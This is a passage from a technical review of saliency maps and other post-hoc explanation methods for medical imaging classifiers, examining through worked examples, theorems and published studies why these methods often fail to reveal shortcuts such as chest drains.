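The simplest map starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight then measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate it by a linear model for images very close to the patient's image $x_0$:

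$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x = x_0}$$

Here $S$ is the score before the model converts it into a probability, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The map shows $|g_i|$, the size of the input gradient at each pixel. The pixels with the largest values would change the score most if someone altered them very slightly.

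A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, giving $g_i x_i$. In a linear model this product is the pixel's contribution to the score, and in a deep network it is an estimate of that contribution. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with the value 0 can never appear on the map. If 0 stands for black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will not show the ball. In a chest X-ray, air looks dark and a drain looks bright, so multiplying by brightness dims the air-filled space beside a collapsed lung on the map and emphasises the drain.

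The gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. A network's response to a drain could level off similarly, so that making an obvious drain slightly brighter would not raise the score.

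Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The attributions of all the pixels always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness, so integrated gradients divide the difference in score between the image and the baseline among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for recognising objects. That choice is less natural for a chest X-ray, where air appears black and the disease is air in the wrong place.

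Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a single pixel can swing widely between images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\hat{g}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

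SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image. Noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range usually gave the clearest maps, with little improvement beyond 50 copies. But Smilkov and colleagues judged clarity by eye because they had no correct map to compare with, and they acknowledged that the speckle SmoothGrad reduces might accurately reflect what the network does.

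### Keeping only the positive evidence

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced as a new version of an earlier visualisation method, changes how the gradient travels back through the network. At each ReLU unit, the ordinary gradient continues only if the unit was active for this image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that guided backpropagation adds a second condition and also discards the signal if it is negative. With $h$ for the unit's input and $r$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above, the two rules are

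$$\text{gradient: } r \cdot \mathbf{1}[h > 0], \qquad \text{guided: } r \cdot \mathbf{1}[h > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output on which every unit is active and every step has a positive effect. The question is therefore which pixels provide positive evidence all the way up the network. The maps are sharp but can be almost independent of the diagnosis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a dog and a cat for which the map explaining "dog" and the map explaining "cat" look nearly the same.

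Grad-CAM, their own method, works with regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM gives feature map $A^k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the score over its $Z$ grid cells, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

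The result is a grid that shows where the network found patterns that raise the score. The grid had 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. In a DenseNet-121 that receives images of 512 by 512 pixels, it has 16 by 16 cells, and software stretches it to cover the X-ray.

Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM both discard negative evidence, so they can fail to show shortcuts that make a model miss a disease. In the skin cancer data that Nauta and colleagues studied, coloured patches appeared only with benign lesions. If a patch lowers a model's melanoma score, a map of that score from either method will tend to leave the patch out. A developer would have to compute a map of the benign score to see it.

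### A classifier with two inputs

A very small model shows how much the choice of method and patient can matter. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers. The disease sign $x_1$ is 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible and 0 if not, and $x_2$ records a chest drain in the same way. Its score is

$$S = 1 \cdot x_1 + 2 \cdot x_2$$

The model is badly flawed, since a healed patient with a drain scores 2 and a patient with an untreated collapsed lung scores 1. This is how the methods explain it, with the attribution of the disease sign first and that of the drain second:

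| Method | Disease sign and drain (score 3) | Disease sign, no drain (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with neither | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with a drain only | 1 and 0 | 1 and −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0.5 for each | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and −1 |

Gradient times input reveals the model's reliance on the drain for the patient who has one. For the patient without a drain, it assigns 1 to the disease sign and 0 to the drain, even though the model's parameters are the same. The missing drain still affects this patient's score, which would be 3 instead of 1 if the tube were present. If the hospital treats scores above 1.5 as positive, the classifier misses this untreated case, and the saliency map highlights the lung.

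Whether a saliency map shows the effect of a missing drain depends on the baseline. If the baseline has neither feature, the missing drain scores 0, because the image and the baseline don't differ in that feature. If the baseline has a drain, the missing drain scores −2, but the drain in the patient who has one scores 0. Neither baseline therefore shows the drain's effect in both patients. A baseline halfway between the two does, but a real image like that would show a faint tube, which the network may never have seen in training.

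The input gradient avoids this problem only because the model is linear, which makes the drain's gradient 2 in both columns. If $4 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$ replaces $2 \cdot x_2$, every patient keeps the same score, but the drain's gradient is 0 when no drain is present. Deep networks contain many such units. Grad-CAM has a similar limitation, because a feature map that responds only to drains is zero everywhere on an X-ray without one.

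### Explanations other than maps

Post-hoc explanations also include concept scores and training-point ranking, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined alongside saliency maps in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

A concept score measures how much the model's output depends on a concept that the user has defined. The best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), could use a set of X-rays with drains and a set without to find the direction in the model's representation that separates them. It would then report the share of pneumothorax images for which a small step in that direction raises the model's pneumothorax score. Unlike a saliency map, the result refers to a named concept and covers many patients, but the user must first think of testing for drains.

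Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much they influence the model's output or loss for one test image. If most of the top-ranked images show drained lungs, a developer might suspect a shortcut. The usual technique, influence functions, estimates what would happen if an image had been given more or less weight in training, without retraining the model.

### A location is not a reason

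A bright region on a saliency map is compatible with several explanations of the score. Doctors insert a chest drain into the space where air has collected, so the tube can run close to the edge of the lung. If a 16 by 16 map covers an X-ray 40 cm wide, each cell is about 2.5 cm across, which is wide enough to contain both the tube and the lung edge. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an example in which Grad-CAM locates a cat, but the coarse map doesn't show why the network calls it a tiger cat. They combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to bring out details such as stripes.

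Finer maps reduce the overlap but do not identify the property that the model uses. The same pixels have brightness, texture and sharpness, and together they form a shape of a certain size. In the glaucoma experiment by Sourget and colleagues, the size of the visible area around the optic disc indicated the diagnosis. A map highlighting that area could have looked reasonable to an eye doctor.

Scanner noise, blur and compression can affect the whole image, and a saliency map then spreads their influence over all of it. Suppose the average brightness of a 512 by 512 image adds 2 to the score, while a 500-pixel lung edge adds 1. Each of the 262,144 pixels receives about 0.000008 for brightness, and each pixel of the edge receives 0.002. The edge looks about 260 times brighter on the map even though it contributes half as much to the score. Adding up the attributions outside the edge would reveal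 the imbalance, but few people looking at a heat map do that. Of the cues Adebayo and colleagues tested, saliency maps handled a blurred background worst.

The display can also mislead, because software often rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A strong influence in one patient's image can then have the same colour as a very weak one in another's. The colours show which region mattered most in an image, but not how much it mattered.

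Even a perfect account of each pixel's contribution would not show how the contributions combine. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while another method, based on an economic rule for sharing costs, assigns half to each. Both satisfy completeness, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". They also state that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. A classifier that counts a drain only when the lung also looks abnormal would have this kind of logic.

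### An impossibility result

Even a better formula may not settle whether the score depends on a given pixel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know whether changing the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray would change the predicted probability of disease.

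The theorem covers every method with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the attribution of a feature depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline places some weight on values outside the small interval that the user is asking about.
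- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

A black baseline usually meets the first assumption for any pixel that is not close to black. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption for piecewise linear behaviour.

Under these assumptions, suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Call the probability of recognising a sensitive model the sensitivity, and the probability of recognising an insensitive one the specificity, each for the least favourable model. Then

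$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The idea behind the proof can be shown with one pixel of the watermark, whose brightness is 0.8 in the patient's image and 0 in the baseline. One model ignores the pixel. In another, the score rises by 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls at a constant rate, returning to its starting value at 0.8 and continuing to fall beyond it. Completeness makes the pixel's attribution equal to the difference between the scores at brightness 0 and 0.8, which is zero for both models. Yet brightening the pixel by 0.1 from its value in the patient's image leaves the first model's score unchanged and lowers the second's by 0.15. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the patient's image,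 some model in the class has both.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that every map is wrong. For a linear model, all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues discuss recover its behaviour correctly. Because training might rarely produce models like those in the proof, they also examined a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and proved that in a suitable setting the attribution has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases. They then trained networks on three standard sets of small images, where five methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, did about as well as guessing. That experiment changed one pixel at a time, so it is weaker evidence about large visible cues such as a drain, which covers thousands of pixels.

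The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It also does not apply to Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, whose values do not generally add up to a difference in score, but this does not guarantee that those two methods are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model more directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the score each time. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a change in output of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A developer who suspects that a model relies on drains can start with far fewer evaluations, by erasing the drain from some X-rays and scoring them again, provided the edits are realistic.

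### Why the model stays the same

Suppose now that a map is accurate and does expose the drain. The classifier still relies on it, for reasons that take four steps to set out:

1. A trained classifier's parameters determine its behaviour, so the same image always gets the same score.
2. Computing a post-hoc explanation reads those parameters but does not change them.
3. Therefore neither computing an explanation nor looking at it changes the score of any image.
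4. Stopping the model from using the drain on patients therefore requires something further, such as new data, a new loss, an edit to the model or a decision not to deploy it.

The first premise assumes that the software does not add randomness or continue to learn while in use. If it does continue to learn, the learning can change its behaviour, but the saliency map still does not.

The second premise can look doubtful because maps and training use the same machinery. Both send gradients backwards through the network. Training uses the gradient of the loss to update the parameters:

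$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}$$

A gradient map computes $\partial S / \partial x$, the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to the image $x$, without updating the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation alters the backward signal, but the forward pass still computes the scores with the original parameters.

Selvaraju and colleagues report that VGG-16, a standard network, misclassified 30.38% of images with each of the three methods that explained the network as it was. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), required them to change the network's final layers and retrain it, and that version misclassified 33.40%. Obtaining an explanation can therefore involve changing the model, but in this case the change came from the retraining, which happened before anyone saw a map.

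A decision not to deploy the classifier leaves its reliance on the drain as it was and only keeps it away from patients.

### What maps are used for

Researchers who design saliency maps, and others, claim that the maps can provide assurance, though the designers do not say that their maps repair models. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that retina specialists may use integrated gradients to build trust in a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and show a photograph in which the attributions fall on visible lesions. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that explanations allow physicians to validate predictions and detect reliance on artefacts. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe Grad-CAM in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* as a widely used tool for auditing medical imaging models.

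This kind of assurance can have the same practical effect as falsely claiming to have fixed the model, because a team that believes the shortcut is absent has no reason to retrain. In the model with two inputs, a developer could apply gradient times input to a hundred patients without drains and get a hundred maps that show no sign of the shortcut. Maps for patients with drains would reveal it immediately. A team that presents a few reassuring maps as validation therefore needs to state how it chose the images and whether they included patients with the suspected cue.

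Saliency maps do sometimes help indirectly, by prompting someone to fix the model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that analyses molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. They then found that the network's design did not fully combine the information about atoms and bonds. They also found that in a program that classifies questions, the name "Charles" had become a cue for a yes/no answer. Selvaraju and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM can help models generalise by identifying bias in a dataset.

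All of this is compatible with the argument, which concerns what changes the model rather than what motivates people to change it. But the indirect benefit depends on the cue appearing on the map, somebody recognising it as a shortcut, and that person having the data, access and authority to act. A hospital that has bought finished software may only be able to complain to the vendor or stop using it. A map is also not always necessary, since the radiologist working with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the drains by reviewing the classifier's errors. Batchuluun and colleagues build the map into training itself, but then it is no longer post-hoc.

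A doctor can also use the map without changing the model, by discounting a high score when the map is brightest along a drain. This offers some protection against false alarms in patients who have already been treated. It helps much less with an untreated pneumothorax that gets a low score, because the X-ray contains no drain for the map to highlight.

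## Whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut to the people who read them

To discount a high score, a doctor must notice that the map is bright along the drain and understand why that matters. Researchers have examined how likely this is, some by comparing maps numerically and others by showing them to people. Most of these studies use a model with a known shortcut, because otherwise the researchers could not tell whether a map is right.

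### Models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray. They wanted to know whether post-hoc explanations would alert her to the shortcut.

Their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis on knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. For each task, the team added a cue to the training images of one class and then trained a model as usual. The cue was a tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, it marked children who had not yet reached puberty.

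Training on such images does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue, so the team measured reliance with a spurious score. For a cue that accompanies class $j$, it is

$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the cue} \;\big|\; \text{model does not predict } j \text{ without the cue}\big)$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than the one before puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to that stage. The score is then 180/200, or 0.9. Only the cue changes between the two predictions, so the score measures the model's reliance on the cue itself. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

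For each image, the team computed four saliency maps, using the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They then compared maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that the spurious and the normal model produce for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because an engineer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
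- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the cue as well.

For all three, the team used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

### What the maps showed

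These are the results for the hand X-rays, averaged over five models trained from different random starting points:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
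| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps work fairly well for someone who already suspects the tag and has images that contain it. They work less well on the knee X-rays, where every method except guided backpropagation had a known-signal value of only about 0.5. To confirm a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain it, and for the class that it accompanies.

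The maps failed on blur, barely resembling the ideal map even when models demonstrably relied on the blurred background. This fits the way saliency maps dilute an influence that covers a large area. However, an appendix table makes the evidence less clear than the main results suggest. It gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur models under a label that the paper does not define, while the matching table for the tag roughly agrees with the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.

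A bright tag in a saliency map also does not prove that the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps of tagged images with the same ideal map. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays, not far below the values for the spurious models. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps reached 0.76 with normal models and 0.71 with spurious ones, so they resembled the tag slightly more when the model ignored it.

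The other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, a concept-based method, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested for those cues, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When the team tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

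When the model relied on the cue, more of the top-ranked images in training-point ranking contained it. But a user has to start from a test image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images share. The share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class could also mislead the user, because it was higher in the spurious models, which makes them look better than the normal ones.

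A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so in principle its users do not need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. In a trial by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### How much the similarity scores mean

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps do not warn of an unknown shortcut, but their cause-for-concern values support this less clearly than the conclusion implies. For three of the four methods, the tag values lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale. The spurious and normal models therefore produced rather different maps even for images without a tag.

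That difference may still be useless to the engineer, who has no second model to compare with. Two normal models that start from different random weights may also produce different maps. The tables do not include a comparison of two such models, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.37 reflects the shortcut or ordinary variation between models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the measures more fundamentally in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They built artificial explanations for a model that distinguishes hearts from ovals and relies on a stripe. One set of heat maps was ideal by construction, and another was pure noise. The known-signal measure gave 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise. The cause-for-concern values were 0.991 and 0.996, and the false-alarm values were 0.990 and 0.996. Somebody who saw only these numbers could not tell that one set of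 maps contained no information.

Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The formula for SSIM suggests how both results can be right. For two maps $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

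where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Software usually sets $C_2$ to 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated noise maps with equal means and variances have no covariance, so their similarity is $C_2/(2\sigma^2 + C_2)$. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this is 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it is 0.95, because the constant now outweighs the variance. The same kind of noise can therefore look completely different or almost identical, depending on how strongly the values vary within the assumed range.

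Scaling may not fully explain what Cardozo and colleagues found. The 2022 results still have some value, because the values in those experiments range from 0.13 to 0.88, so the measure did separate some maps from others. But the labels "weak" and "moderate" cannot carry over from one set of maps to another without a baseline.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, which trains a classifier to decide from an explanation alone whether the explained model relies on a planted cue. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the score means the same thing for heat maps, concepts and ranked training images.

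The images came from two collections of simple geometric shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each.

Heat maps made with integrated gradients scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise on the first collection. On the second, they scored at least 0.98 for all three cues. The classifier did almost as well on the second collection when the image had no cue and belonged to a class that never had one during training. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use, but they did not test this on people.

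So an explanation can contain information about a shortcut without its reader noticing the shortcut. This is compatible with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, who were interested in what a practitioner would notice.

The classifier was also trained on 70 models with the exact shortcut it was meant to detect, an advantage no hospital has. Because the spurious models were trained on altered images and the normal ones on clean images, the classifier may have learned to recognise any trace of that difference rather than reliance on the shortcut.

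For chest X-rays, the choice of explanation method seems to matter a great deal. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers on X-rays with three kinds of artificial cue and compared five post-hoc methods with Attri-Net, a network that produces explanations as part of its design. SHAP and Attri-Net performed best, and the researchers concluded that both can reliably identify faulty models. This is more encouraging than the results with gradient maps, but the researchers had planted the cues and could score the explanations against them. Their test is therefore closer to the known-signal measure than to a search for an unknown shortcut.

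### Checks without a planted cue

An older test checks only whether a map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining it. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps changed little when the team randomised the higher layers. According to the 2022 paper, other researchers found the same insensitivity in methods that, like guided backpropagation, keep only positive signals.

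In the planted-cue experiments, guided backpropagation was the best method for finding a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms. This may be because its maps mainly trace sharp edges. A map of that kind will highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it, and will look much the same for a spurious and a normal model when no tag is present.

Later papers disputed how much the randomisation test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that its results depend partly on the task. If the object that determines the label also has the strongest edges in the image, a correct map and an edge detector highlight the same pixels, so their similarity is not evidence that the map is faulty. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the 2018 conclusions might come from the choice of images.

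Binder and colleagues (2023) found problems with the randomisation test. The lower layers still work while the higher ones are random, and patterns that produced strong activations before randomisation tend to still influence the output strongly, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative noise passes the test easily because it differs every time.

Failing the test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but not to reject it automatically, and a method that passes may still be uninformative. The test also does not measure whether a reader would recognise a drain.

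Another approach is to compare maps with radiologists' outlines of the disease, as *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) did for seven methods. Grad-CAM generally located the disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than radiologists who outlined the same images. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, such as the edge of a small pneumothorax.

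This is good evidence against using a saliency map to show a doctor where the disease is. It is harder to interpret as a test for shortcuts. A map may miss the radiologist's outline because the method describes the model badly, or because the model uses something outside the outline. If a classifier relied only on the chest drain, a map that matched the radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung would be wrong about the model.

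### Readers with and without a warning

To study how people use explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The team warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. Some participants saw explanations, and a control group saw only the model's predictions.

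The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it. A warning alone did not help, since the warned control group rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

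The explanations had some effect. Among participants who received no warning, the spurious model's median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation. The lower rating with training-point ranking probably reflects general caution, because the normal model also received a 3. With SmoothGrad, however, the normal model's median rating was one point higher than the spurious model's. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but the maps may have given participants doubts about the spurious model that were too weak to make them reject it.

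TCAV probably worked partly because it scores named concepts, so a participant who had heard about spurious tags could see from the scores whether the model used them. With a SmoothGrad map, the participant has to find the tag, recognise it and judge how much it matters. The study is weaker evidence about radiologists, who know X-rays far better than most people know dog breeds but may never have trained a model.

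### Clinicians and biased predictions

Jabbour and several colleagues from the age and heart failure experiments tested clinicians in a randomised study, which JAMA published in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the participants, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

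Some of the predictions came from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray. The study is therefore a fairly direct test of the claim by Borra and colleagues that explanations let physicians detect when a model relies on artefacts.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw standard predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not reduce this harm. The original paper gives these changes in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

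Explanations reduced the loss from biased predictions by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). This result does not rule out a modest benefit, but even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model and its explanations than with no AI at all.

An age shortcut is hard to recognise from a heat map. The map can highlight the bones, but the clinician has to work out that the bones look old and that the model is treating age as a sign of pneumonia. The study did not test a chest drain or a text marker, which might have been easier to recognise. The participants were not radiologists, and they made their judgments from written cases.

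Studies of diagnostic accuracy in other fields also find small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but such trust does not help against shortcuts if clinicians extend it to a faulty model.

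*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* provides a more favourable hint from a study of clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without them. Confidence therefore moved further in the right direction with explanations in both cases, but the standard errors were large, and accuracy changed by similar amounts with and without explanations. A shortcut also differs from an occasional wrong prediction because it can produce many correct predictions before it fails.

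### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

Saliency maps have exposed shortcuts, and the clearest cases involve a visible object. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier of everyday photographs recognised horses by a watermark, which appeared on about 20% of the horse pictures in its training data. Adebayo and colleagues cite other successes, including the COVID-19 models and a classifier that identified wolves by snow in the background. They add that in most such demonstrations someone already suspected the shortcut.

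The rarer the cue, the more maps a person must look at to find it. If a watermark appears on 20% of the images, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of including at least one watermarked image. If it appears on 1%, the chance is only 10%, and reaching 90% takes about 230 images. The reader must then notice the watermark and realise that it is not peculiar to one image. Several newer methods therefore combine the maps of many images.

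Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heat maps automatically, so that a person could inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of images. The method doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but the clusters depend mainly on where a map is bright. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark that appears in different corners would probably end up in several clusters.

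### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens group the maps by what the bright pixels depict. Their segment attribution tables use a second program that outlines parts of an image and names them, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". If $M_k$ is the set of pixels in segment $k$ and $A_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, the table records the average

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k} A_i$$

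for each segment and ranks the segments by its size. Averaging over many images then shows which parts usually matter most, even if they change position.

To test this, Hinns and Martens trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once it appeared on about 15% of the zebra training pictures. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test images stayed similar until the share exceeded 25%, so between about 15% and 25% the tables revealed a cue that comparing accuracy would have missed.

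In a second experiment, the classifiers recognised human activities that each usually took place in particular surroundings, such as diving under water. A network trained on more varied pictures gave more weight to the person and generally less to the surroundings. This comparison could help a developer check whether new training data had the intended effect.

The watermark experiment tested a favourable case, however. Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of twelve segments for the program to find, and every picture used for the tables contained a watermark. A developer who left it off the list would get no row for it. The program can also choose segments itself, but the developer then relies on it to find and name the right object. For X-rays, it would have to recognise chest drains, but none of the experiments used medical images. A change in blur or overall brightness has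 no outline, so it would not appear as a segment.

### Comparing where models look

OSCAR, a method Achara and colleagues introduced in 2025, can detect cues that people cannot see. The user has to suspect a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, but does not have to guess where it appears in the image.

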